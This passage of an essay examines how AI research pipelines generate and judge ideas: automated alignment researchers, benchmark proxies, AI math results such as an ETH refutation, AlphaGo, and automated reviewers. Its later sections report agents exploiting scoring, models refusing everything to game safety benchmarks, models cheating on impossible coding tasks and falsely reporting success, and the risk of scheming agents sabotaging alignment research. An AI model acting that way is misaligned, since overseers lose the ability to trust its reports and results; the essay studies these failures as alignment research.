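1. It read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier results, searched the web, and ranked a few candidate methods.
2. It wrote a short paper on its first choice, including the reasons to expect it to work but no results.
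3. A monitor read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. A separate program scored the trained model, and the result went onto the leaderboard for the whole team to read.

In the first step, a critic ranks the methods from their descriptions, as in an ordinary pipeline. But a team could test about 150 methods, so a method that lost in one round could still be tested later.

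Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method closed, then took the geometric mean across benchmarks. Uneven results lower this mean. A method that closes 64%, 64% and 1% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 43% but a geometric mean of 16%. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified whatever their score.

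By this measure, the best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap, according to *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an earlier version of the report.

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods in ways that the agents hadn't optimized for. For every failure, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times the size. They also used Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents scenarios and talks to the model being tested, and a judge rates the tested model's worst behaviour. The trained models were safer than the untrained ones for almost every failure and length of conversation. This is stronger evidence of transfer than the weak-to-strong study provided, although the hidden benchmarks were designed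 to measure the same mechanism of failure.

In an early trial on a large model, Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to fix all ten failures in an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It could create training data but not change the training method. Its best attempt closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. But the search used Petri scores to choose among more than 50 attempts, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

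### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 people to propose methods for the same benchmarks. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The team implemented each idea as written and trained the model with it three times.

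The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. For jailbreaks, the agents closed 67% of the gap, compared with 10% for the best human idea. For sycophancy, the figures were 26% and 12%.

Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't see a result and try again. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of three points, the best would look about eight points better than it was. An eight-point error is too small to explain the difference for jailbreaks but could account for much of the difference for sycophancy.

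The size of the agents' lead also depends on which human figure is used. In a summary of the study, Anthropic reports that the agents closed an average of 85% of the deception gap across several runs, while six human proposals closed an average of 20%. This compares the best of many attempts with an average attempt. Anthropic also reports in the summary that the agents' best method, at 82%, did 20% better than the best human proposal, which puts that proposal at about 68%.

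The two deception methods were also similar. Both used the model's own honest answers as examples to train it to answer the same way under pressure as when asked plainly. The human proposal concentrated on prompts where the model gave in. The agent's method added pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, so the model had to learn to correct falsehoods instead of just contradicting people. A researcher with 150 attempts might well have arrived at something similar.

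To test whether human ideas would help the agents, Chen and colleagues ran 30 teams that each started from one of the human proposals and 30 that chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Every team already had human ideas from the same literature survey, so the result shows only that adding one more made little difference, not that the agents could do without them.

### Convergence on published methods

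The agents won these comparisons with familiar ideas. Of the methods they proposed for sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one of two answers. Each was the dominant approach to its problem in the literature.

The automated researchers could change approach when the results were clear. On jailbreaks and on a failure called concealing uncertainty, they mostly began by training models to imitate good answers, then switched to preference optimization once it scored better. But both methods were already well known.

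Three models also rated the novelty of the ideas on scales from 1 to 100. On the scale for how surprising an idea would be to someone who knew the literature, the human proposals averaged 42, a random sample of the agents' proposals 33, and the agents' winning methods 36. The agents got better results by refining ordinary ideas, which were slightly less original than the people's.

Chen and colleagues tried to widen the search for jailbreak methods by giving each of the five agents in a team a different human idea. They measured idea diversity by sorting methods into eight families and calculating the Shannon entropy, −Σ p × log₂ p, where p is the share of recent methods in each family. The entropy ranges from 0, when every method belongs to the same family, to 3 bits, when all eight families are equally common.

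Teams with five different ideas started at 1.9 bits of entropy, compared with 1.5 for teams whose members shared one idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, both groups and the teams with no human idea were near 0.4 bits. A team would have an entropy of 0.4 bits if 92% of its methods came from one family and 8% from another. With seven runs of each type, the three kinds of team scored similarly, and those without human ideas finished slightly ahead.

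Nobody retrained these agents on their results, so reinforcement learning can't have caused the narrowing. A more likely cause is that every agent could read the leaderboard and copy the code of whichever method was winning. Copying the leader is a sensible way to raise a score, but it leaves few agents working on anything that might take longer to succeed.

### The novelty gate

Chen and colleagues then tried forcing the agents to be original. They repeated the search for sycophancy and power seeking with one change: an agent could train a method only if a judge, Claude Sonnet 5 with web search, scored the proposed method above 60 for surprise. On the judge's scale, most solid but incremental papers belong between 41 and 60, and scores from 61 to 80 are for combinations or components that most researchers wouldn't think of trying. An agent whose proposal failed lost that round but could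 try again without limit.

This critic removes familiar ideas rather than selecting those it thinks are good, and the benchmarks measure the quality of what remains. It therefore has to detect unusual ideas without necessarily understanding why they would work.

| | Sycophancy, no gate | Sycophancy, gate | Power seeking, no gate | Power seeking, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's surprise score | 39 | 64 | 42 | 66 |
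| Winner's distance from earlier work | 47 | 57 | 47 | 69 |
| Benchmark gap closed | 23% | 34% | 41% | 41% |
| Petri audit | safer | less safe | less safe | safer |

The last row compares the two winning methods for the same failure. The unusual method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one at every conversation length. The unusual method for sycophancy was barely safer than the untrained model, although it had the higher benchmark score.

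The agents could therefore produce methods that surprised the judge and worked at least as well on the benchmarks, but they seldom did so unless the gate required it. Schaeffer and colleagues saw the same pattern when they asked models for metaphors. A generator that gives a developer only ordinary proposals may still be able to produce surprising ones.

It is harder to say how unusual the methods were, because a model judged their novelty both at the gate and in the final comparison, and no human expert checked whether the winning methods were new. Sternlicht and colleagues found that rewording the prompt can reverse a model's judgements of novelty. Gupta and Pruthi found that models often fail to find the source of a disguised idea when they have to search for it. An agent that can resubmit without limit may also learn to describe a method in a way that the judge rates as novel. Even if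 no agent did this, choosing only proposals that scored above 60 would inflate the scores somewhat.

The gain on sycophancy could also be due to chance, since there was only one gated run for each failure. In other sycophancy experiments, Chen and colleagues removed parts of the system, such as the forum or internet access, and single runs closed from 17% to 29% of the gap. They report that results varied more between repeated runs of the same condition than between conditions. An increase from 23% to 34% is therefore weak evidence that novelty helped. The result does suggest that requiring novelty need not reduce performance much.

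### Whether diversity helps

In the weak-to-strong study, diversity seemed to matter a great deal. The nine agents that reached a PGR of 0.97 each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Another nine agents started without suggestions. They soon settled on a few approaches, improved more slowly and finished with a lower PGR, though Anthropic reports that it was still almost three times the human baseline.

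In the ten-failures study, how widely the agents explored did not correlate with how well they did, and the teams with five different human ideas gained nothing from them.

The simplest explanation for the conflicting results is luck, since only one pair of teams tested the effect of starting points in the weak-to-strong study. The jailbreak finding is more reliable because that experiment had seven runs of each kind, but it didn't test the effect of lasting diversity. Its human ideas kept the search varied for only the first 20 or so methods before it returned to one family, while the different starting points in the weak-to-strong study kept the agents apart.

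The problems also differed in how much was already known. The literature already contained good methods for sycophancy and jailbreaks, and each team began by surveying them, so most of the work was refinement. No known method came close to solving the weak-to-strong problem, so a team that settled on an approach early was likely to pick a poor one. Diversity should therefore be more useful when nobody yet knows which approach is right.

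Another experiment suggests that access to the right kind of method matters more than variety. Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy search with restrictions on how agents could train the model. Agents that could only train it to imitate example answers, which they could construct however they liked, closed 4.5% of the gap. Agents that could also train the model to match the probabilities computed by a frozen copy of itself closed 18.7%, and unrestricted agents closed 26.4%. The agents limited to imitation proposed the most methods but closed the least of the gap. In Wiggins's terms, they were searching a space that contained little of value, so more variety within it would not have helped.

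Anthropic suggests that agents might make up for poor research taste by trying so many ideas that they reach the ones a researcher with excellent taste would have chosen. That is plausible when a trial takes 30 minutes and costs a few dollars. It works less well if the ideas are all versions of one method, and it doesn't work for questions whose answers can't be scored.

### A metric is also a critic

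Although using a benchmark means testing an idea instead of reading about it, as a critic does, the benchmark is still what Campbell called a vicarious selector. It stands in for what people care about, which is how a model behaves in use. In both studies, agents sometimes exploited the scoring instead of solving the problem. Even when agents don't exploit the scoring, the search can end with a method that scores well on the metric and achieves little else.

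Chen and colleagues demonstrated this by having teams optimize for a single benchmark. One team worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark it optimized. On two others it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, where the negative figure means the trained model was worse than before. But it closed 69.4% on a fourth, which tests models that use software tools.

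In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, three teams of eight agents each optimized a different benchmark. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but each team's average change on three benchmarks it hadn't seen was close to zero. Testing only on the benchmarks the teams had optimized would have suggested that all three had made models safer.

Part of the reason is that a model can do well on these tests of harmful requests by refusing everything, including harmless requests. Chen and colleagues checked for this separately. On one benchmark, mostly useless models would have had the highest scores without this check. The methods that failed it closed an average of 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed.

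The check on general abilities also had limits. For all ten failures, the selected methods lowered the score on a test of following precise instructions, and for five of them the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. The methods still passed because the test was too small to rule out chance as the cause of drops this size.

Combining several benchmarks helped, since the methods chosen that way worked on tests the agents hadn't seen. But the combined score became less informative near the top. For each of two failures, Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different parts of the leaderboard, using Petri's 1-to-10 scale, where lower is safer.

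| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Lowest tenth | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all of the improvement came between the bottom and the middle of the leaderboard. The winning deception method was no safer than a mid-ranked one, although the agents had spent many more hours finding it. Eight methods are too few to establish a rule, and the small models may have reached the limit of what half an hour of training can do. But the pattern resembles what Gui and colleagues found in some reward models, which could tell good answers from bad ones but couldn't pick out the best of the good answers.

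A metric can also screen out good ideas. The score is a geometric mean, so a method that completely fixes two benchmarks but leaves a third unchanged scores zero, the same as a method that does nothing. The leaderboard would give other agents no reason to build on it, even if it contained the best idea of the run.

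## Discoveries by AI in mathematics and the sciences

Mathematics has a stricter test than a benchmark, which is only a proxy for what people want. A computer can check whether a proof follows from the axioms. Some of the most striking recent discoveries by AI come from fields with tests like this. In other fields, the final test is a laboratory experiment or a reader's judgment. What an AI system's results show depends heavily on which kind of test was used.

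### What a proof checker accepts

A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Its core, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows by a fixed set of logical rules. Mathematicians skip obvious steps when writing for each other, but Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that Lean requires all of them.

A proof checker's rules cover only whether one line follows from others. The result doesn't depend on which methods have worked before, which ones experts like, or whether anyone expected the theorem to be true, so typicality bias can't affect it. A correct proof by an unheard-of method passes as easily as a routine one.

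A checker can't help decide what to try, because it only passes or fails a proof. It gives the same result for a proof with one missing step as for a hopeless one, and for a trivial theorem as for a great one. The generator, or the person directing it, has to judge what is promising.

A checker can also favour some fields in practice, because some kinds of argument are harder to write in its language. In *Complexity and Lean* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example from his own field, which studies how much time and memory problems require. He found that Claude could formalize the difficult step of a famous short proof, an argument about probabilities, without much trouble. The hard part to formalize was that a computer can quickly carry out a few simple operations on strings of bits, a step so obvious that he had left it out of his own write-up.

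This handicap is shrinking. Fortnow added a note to the post because OpenAI had since released a Lean proof of the result he had said lacked one. Mathematicians expected the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem to take years, but Claude finished it in 11 days, proving 30,300 theorems in the process.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI models proved a result about 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, that most experts had thought false. A 3-SAT formula has n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". The problem is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying all the choices takes 2^n steps. The best algorithms known before October took about 1.31^n steps, or 2^(0.39n).

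In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this kind of improvement has a limit. Under their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c greater than zero. Better algorithms could bring the 0.39 down, but never below c. Under a stronger version, SETH, the time needed gets close to 2^n as the conditions get longer.

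Nobody could prove either hypothesis, but theorists assumed them to show that other problems are hard. If ETH holds, for example, the best way to find k people who all know each other in a group of n is essentially to check every set of k.

On October 26, OpenAI and Anthropic each released an algorithm that refutes ETH, and SETH with it. Fortnow describes OpenAI's version in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), also on Computational Complexity. Apart from a smaller factor, it takes

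2^(O(n × log log n / √log n))

steps, where O stands for an unstated constant. The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any c. It does so very slowly. With base-2 logarithms and a constant of 1, the fraction is 0.97 for a million variables and still 0.13 for 2^10,000 variables.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) credits an internal research version of Claude with finding the core algorithm without human input. The paper's online record labels the text mostly AI-generated and rates human understanding of it as "some parts". OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding. OpenAI recruited three theorists, including Impagliazzo and Paturi, to lead that work for the Exponential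 Time Hypothesis (ETH).

Other experts accepted the result within days. Fortnow hadn't checked the proof himself, but two days after the announcement he wrote that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted simpler proofs of weaker bounds. Scott Aaronson (2026) mentioned the news at the end of a blog post as the latest in an "endless buffet" of AI results. Fortnow also pointed out that the result gives nothing new for other famous hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

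After the checker had run, readers still had to confirm that the formal statement in Lean means the same as the theorem in the paper. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound than its paper. Szeider compared the two in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that the formal statement correctly expresses the intended result, and that the weaker bound is still enough to refute ETH. Anthropic gave this job to AI models, according to a passage from its paper quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Comparing two statements is a much smaller task than judging a proof, and it doesn't require an opinion about the method.

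### Whether a critic would have backed the attempt

In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be fully confident in assumptions such as SETH, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future. His co-blogger Bill Gasarch called ETH "widely believed" in a note he wrote in about 2024. He published the note unchanged in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), after the refutation.

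Gasarch's note also gives his only two reasons for believing ETH, which were that many people had failed to find a faster algorithm and that he thought none existed. He had a better reason for believing that P doesn't equal NP: a fast algorithm for one of a large family of problems would give fast algorithms for all of them. He wished for a similar reason to believe ETH but doubted that anyone would find one.

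Failed attempts are weaker evidence when everyone expects them to fail, because few people then try very hard. For example, an OpenAI model earlier disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood says that belief in the conjecture had probably limited human progress.

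A critic trained on prevailing opinion would probably have given a low score to a proposal to refute ETH, because much of the literature it learned from would have assumed the hypothesis. A low score would also have been reasonable, since people often announce fast algorithms for problems like 3-SAT and are almost always wrong. Suppose that one such claim in 10,000 is right, and that a careful reading finds signs that are 20 times as likely in a right claim as in a wrong one. A claim with those signs still has only a 0.2% chance of being right. It would be sensible for a critic to reject it, but doing so would lose the discovery if the claim were right, whereas a proof checker could check all 10,000 claims.

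Nobody has run this test, though it would be easy with a critic whose training data ended before October 2026. The result might depend on the proposal's wording. Speeding up algorithms for 3-SAT was a respectable project, so a proposal for the same work that didn't mention ETH might have scored well. The critic's training data might also matter, because Ryan Williams, the third theorist OpenAI recruited, had publicly doubted SETH for years. A critic trained only on his views might have been more encouraging than one trained on everyone's.

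A critic can also approve an attempt it rates as likely to fail, if success would be valuable enough. This matters for a pipeline with a checker, because most of its attempts fail. Earlier in October, OpenAI released manuscripts solving 372 open problems. Fortnow notes in *Open No More* (2026) that these were under 10% of the problems the company had given its AI, so the full list must have had more than 3,700. A well-calibrated critic that approved only attempts with at least an even chance of success would have rejected at least four-fifths of that list.

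The experts readily recognized the proof once it existed. ETH is therefore a good example of the third meaning of "cannot recognize", in which a critic rejects an idea on first reading but accepts it after seeing an argument. In this case, the argument didn't exist until a person or an AI attempted the proof.

Experts cautiously revised their opinions afterwards. Earlier that month, a proof found by an Anthropic model had refuted two other assumptions on Gasarch's list. One was that no algorithm can take substantially fewer than n² steps to find three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers. The best known exponent is now 1.9992. Gasarch suggested a new conjecture with an exponent of 1.5, which he expected to last "at least until AI gives" an algorithm with an exponent of 1.499999. A critic retrained on opinions like this would accept the latest discovery but be almost as likely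 as before to reject the next one.

By his own count, Gasarch was right about only one of his four favourite assumptions, the fourth, which an AI proof had confirmed. This count isn't a fair estimate of how often experts are wrong, because it includes only assumptions that AI settled and leaves out any it may have tried and failed to settle.

### Scoring programs by running them

Running the new 3-SAT algorithm would not have revealed its value. Szeider calculated that the version with the best bound performs only exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. A pipeline that scored algorithms by timing them would therefore have rejected it. Experiments and proofs are both outcome tests, but choosing one over the other can change which ideas a pipeline keeps.

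For many other problems, though, running a program is an excellent test. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2023, was an early example. It repeated four steps:

1. A program drew a few of the best-scoring solutions so far from a database. Each solution was a short piece of code.
2. A language model read them and wrote a new version.
3. The system ran the new code and scored the result.
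4. Code that ran correctly went into the database with its score, and the rest was discarded.

One problem FunSearch worked on was finding the largest possible cap set, a collection of points on a grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, with three positions along each, it found a set of 512 points, while the largest previously known had 496.

No critic judged whether the code looked promising, so an odd-looking solution could survive if it scored well. Selection could still narrow the search, because most new solutions were variations on the highest-scoring ones. To slow this narrowing, the designers kept several separate populations, periodically deleted the worse half of them, and restarted those from the surviving populations. An approach that needed several changes before it scored well could still be lost before those changes were made.

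AlphaEvolve, the 2025 successor, used stronger models and could rewrite whole programs. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. On a collection of more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. So a search with no preference for familiar ideas usually got no further than people already had, though for some of those problems the known answer may be the best possible.

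### Move 37

The critics in the earlier sections mostly learned from people's opinions. A critic can instead learn from outcomes, and the best-known example comes from AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one.

AlphaGo used two kinds of neural network. A policy network, trained on human games, predicted which moves a strong player would make. A value network, trained on the results of games that AlphaGo had played against itself, estimated the chance of winning from a given position. The policy network helped generate moves, and the value network served as a critic.

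In the second game, AlphaGo's 37th move was so unusual that professional commentators first took it for a mistake. The policy network had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo still considered the move because its search gave a bonus to options it had rarely explored. The bonus was smaller for unlikely moves, but it shrank for likely moves each time the search tried them, so the search could eventually try an unlikely one. AlphaGo rated the positions that followed from move 37 above those that followed from the alternatives.

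AlphaGo played a move that a critic trained on expert opinion would have had little reason to choose. AlphaGo won the game, and although a win can't show that a particular move was good, Go professionals soon came to admire this one.

AlphaGo lost the fourth game, which showed the limits of a critic trained on outcomes. Lee's 78th move was another that AlphaGo had given about a one in 10,000 chance of being played. According to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, the value network still put AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70% just after the move, and the estimate collapsed only around move 87. The network had learned from millions of positions with known results, but probably few of them resembled this one.

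Learning from outcomes therefore removes the bias towards what people like, but a critic can still misjudge ideas unlike those in its training data. Go also suits this kind of learning unusually well, because a program can play millions of games and each has a clear winner. A critic of research proposals would need a large collection of completed projects, each of which can take weeks.

### The AI Scientist and its automated reviewer

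The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, produces whole research papers. In the first version, which Lu and colleagues described in 2024, a language model proposed ideas in machine learning and searched the literature to see whether they were new. The system then wrote code, ran experiments and wrote up the results. Finally, an automated reviewer model scored the paper using a conference's reviewing guidelines.

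The automated reviewer predicted conference decisions about as well as human reviewers. Lu and colleagues tested it on 500 papers submitted to ICLR 2022. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers, was 65%, compared with an estimated 66% for human reviewers. This result measures agreement with reviewers, who don't agree very well with each other, and it is little evidence of how well the automated reviewer would judge papers unlike those that people submit.

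The search for earlier work was less reliable. Beel and colleagues (2025) tested the system independently and found that it classed well-known techniques as new, including micro-batching, a standard way to split up training data. Coding errors also caused five of its 12 experiments to fail. Novelty verdicts from language models can change with the wording of a prompt, so an early filter like this one may pass old ideas and reject new ones.

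In 2025, with the organizers' permission, Sakana submitted three papers written entirely by a second version of the system to an ICLR workshop. The human reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated, but not which. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed beforehand. The paper reported that a plausible method for helping neural networks combine what they had learned didn't work well. People had chosen the three submissions from a larger number of generated papers, and Sakana's researchers judged that none of the three met the standard of the main conference.

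*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, published in *Nature* in March 2026, describes the whole project. It also reports that the automated reviewer gave higher scores to papers produced by newer language models. The papers probably did improve, but the scores can't show by how much, because language models tend to share preferences.

These results show that an AI system can write a paper that reviewers accept. Reviewers can't determine by reading whether it can also make a valuable discovery. The accepted paper contained a real experiment, and its negative result adds a little to knowledge. But the system's reviewer did not use an outcome test to decide which papers were best.

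### Google's AI co-scientist

Gottweis and colleagues introduced Google's AI co-scientist in February 2025. A scientist describes a goal in ordinary language, and several AI agents, all running on Google's Gemini model, propose hypotheses, look for flaws in them, and rank them in a tournament. The agents acting as critics choose the ideas, and a laboratory then tests some of them.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, a system from chess. Each hypothesis starts at 1,200. The ranking agent compares two at a time, sometimes by simulating a debate between scientists, and moves points from the loser to the winner. Beating a highly rated rival earns more points. Other agents combine and revise the leading hypotheses, and the new versions enter the tournament. Gottweis and colleagues tested the ratings by running the system on difficult science questions with known answers, and found that answers with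 higher ratings were more often correct.

Biologists then tested some of the hypotheses. For acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, the system suggested existing drugs to try. Specialists chose which to test, and several slowed the growth of cancer cells in a dish. In a study of liver scarring, Gary Peltz of Stanford University tested drugs of three types suggested by the system and two drugs he had picked himself. In miniature livers grown from human cells, two of the system's three types reduced scarring, but neither of the drugs Peltz had picked did.

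Five choices are far too few to compare the system's taste with an expert's. In *New Scientist*, Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics also objected that the successful drugs were already known to act against scarring. The laboratory confirmed that the suggestions worked but couldn't show that they were new.

The most discussed case concerns certain pieces of DNA that spread from one bacterium to another inside the shells of virus-like particles. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know why identical pieces turn up in very different species, when a virus can usually infect only a few. After years of work they had found the answer but hadn't yet published it. The DNA makes its own shell but takes a tail from a virus, and the tail determines which species the particle can enter. The DNA can reach many species by using tails from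 different viruses.

The researchers gave the AI co-scientist a short description of the puzzle, with some background. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was the one they had already confirmed by experiment. The AI had no part in the validation, but the answer wasn't available for it to copy.

*New Scientist* then reported that the background material included a 2023 paper by the same team, which showed that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. Penadés agreed that all the parts of the answer had been published separately, and said that the system had put them together. But the team hadn't made the connection when it wrote that paper. It thought that the DNA could use only tails from viruses in the same cell, and later discovered that the DNA could also pick up tails outside the cell. *New Scientist* suggested that the system may have found the answer because it overlooked this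 supposed limit.

Both sides are partly right. The hypothesis was a short step from the 2023 paper, and the people who asked the question had already narrowed the search. But it was also correct, and specialists had missed it for some time because of something they believed. Boden would call this combinational creativity.

The critic's ranking is at least as interesting as the idea itself. The critic put a correct, unpublished hypothesis first without seeing any experiment that supported it. A critic trained on the team's views in 2023 might have ranked it lower. But this is one success, and it became famous because the answer matched the unpublished finding. A proper test would use many unpublished findings and record how highly the system ranked the right answer each time.

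### New answers and new questions

Most of these successes are new answers to questions that people had already asked. The table shows who chose the question in each case.

| System | What has the last word | Who chose the question |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, on ETH | A proof checker | Theorists, in 1999 |
| FunSearch and AlphaEvolve | A run of the program | The researchers |
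| AI co-scientist | A laboratory experiment | Biologists |
| The AI Scientist | Automated and human reviewers | The system, within a broad topic |

The only system that chose its own questions was also the only one whose results depended on readers' opinions. This is probably because somebody has to decide exactly what would count as success before writing a formal statement or a scoring program, and that decision settles most of the question. The automated alignment researchers, which also did well, worked towards scores that people had defined.

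OpenAI's large release in early October fits the same pattern. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports the company's statement that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. No separate critic had to approve the approach, although the agent must have made many choices of its own. People had supplied the problems and could tell from decades of failed attempts that those problems were hard and worth solving.

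The line between answers and questions isn't always sharp, since a hard problem may need a new concept before anyone can solve it. For Erdős's conjecture, the AI used known mathematical tools in an area where they were new. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model hadn't invented "something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". For ETH, it is too early to tell whether the AI introduced a new concept, because people understand only parts of the proof. The proof has led to new questions, but people raised the ones that Fortnow and Gasarch describe. For example, one researcher noticed a consequence for a different model of computation, and Gasarch proposed his weaker conjectures.

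It can take decades to find out whether a question was worth asking. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), proposed in 1999, was a very good conjecture even though it was false, because it connected problems that had seemed unrelated and guided research for 27 years. A proof checker could eventually show that it was false, but could not have shown at the time that it was worth proposing.

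## Alignment questions that no experiment settles

Some alignment problems can be tested by measuring outcomes. The automated alignment researchers, for example, could train a small model for half an hour and measure whether it had become less sycophantic. For other problems, the decisive test is too dangerous to run. To find out whether a powerful AI would seize control if it could, a developer would have to give it the opportunity, and the AI taking it would be a disaster. Even if the AI didn't take it, the developer couldn't be sure that it would behave the same way when it no longer suspected a test.

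Researchers therefore study proxies that are safer and that they can measure. They test how honestly a model answers questions, look for signs of deception inside its network, or train a small model to misbehave and then try to correct the behavior. These experiments give clear results, but it is hard to judge what the results imply about a more capable model in a situation where failure would do serious harm.

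### How convincing research can be wrong

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a common plan for automating alignment research. Developers first confirm that their current AI agents aren't scheming, meaning that they aren't secretly pursuing a goal of their own. The agents then help research how to align the next generation, which the developers deploy if the evidence looks good enough. That generation helps assess its own successor, and so on. Each round ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model isn't scheming.

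The plan could obviously fail if the agents sabotaged the research, or if nobody found a solution. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and argue that even agents with no hidden goals could produce an assessment that looks convincing but is badly wrong.

Bowkis and colleagues first distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, but people can still judge some of them well. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't say exactly how they know. The problem is hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues give three examples from alignment: deciding what a proxy shows, combining many related pieces of evidence, and choosing which research directions to pursue. The critic in a generate-and-critique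 pipeline has to do the last of these.

Human scientists make such errors too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Physics recovered because experiments could expose the mistake without hurting anyone. In alignment, researchers might discover a mistake by deploying a dangerous AI.

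Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-generated research to be harder to find than errors in human research. Developers train agents on human approval, so the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't look for them. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model taking it. Agents can also produce far more research than people can read carefully. Eventually they may rely on concepts or arguments that people can't follow at all.

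Agents with the same training tend to make the same mistakes, and their papers may share assumptions. Suppose a researcher thinks a new model is equally likely to be scheming or safe. Ten papers then report reassuring results, each twice as likely from a safe model as from a scheming one. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and this theory has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, a scheming model would produce the same reassuring results as a safe one. Taking that chance into account, the probability of scheming falls only to about 9%, and more papers that rely on the theory can hardly lower it further.

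This is a strong argument that such failures are possible, but there is little evidence of how common they would be. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. Testers caught these errors, so the figures don't measure how many errors escape detection. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a better test, in which one team hides errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. Automation might also offset some of the problem, because a developer can keep complete logs of an agent's work and rerun it with changes, which nobody can do with a human researcher.

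### Why the critic makes both kinds of mistake

Without an outcome test, a flawed critic will probably both reject good ideas and accept bad ones. Suppose a generator writes 100 sound proposals and 900 flawed ones. The critic catches every familiar kind of flaw, but 90 of the flawed proposals have only flaws it can't detect. It also rejects half of the sound proposals because they are unlike anything it learned from. It therefore approves 50 sound proposals and 90 flawed ones, so almost two-thirds of the proposals it approves are flawed.

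If researchers could test the ideas, they would soon discover the 90 bad ones, and testing a sample of the rejects would show that the critic was missing good ones. Without a test, they can't find either mistake. Raising the standard for approval doesn't help much, because the critic can't reject an idea for a flaw it can't detect, and a higher standard may exclude more of the sound but unfamiliar ideas.

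Accepting a bad safety argument could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system, while missing a good idea usually just wastes time, unless no other idea would have worked. A developer can therefore use a low standard for deciding what to study and a much higher one for deciding what to rely on, but not if each proposal gets only a single score.

### The dispute over judging and generating

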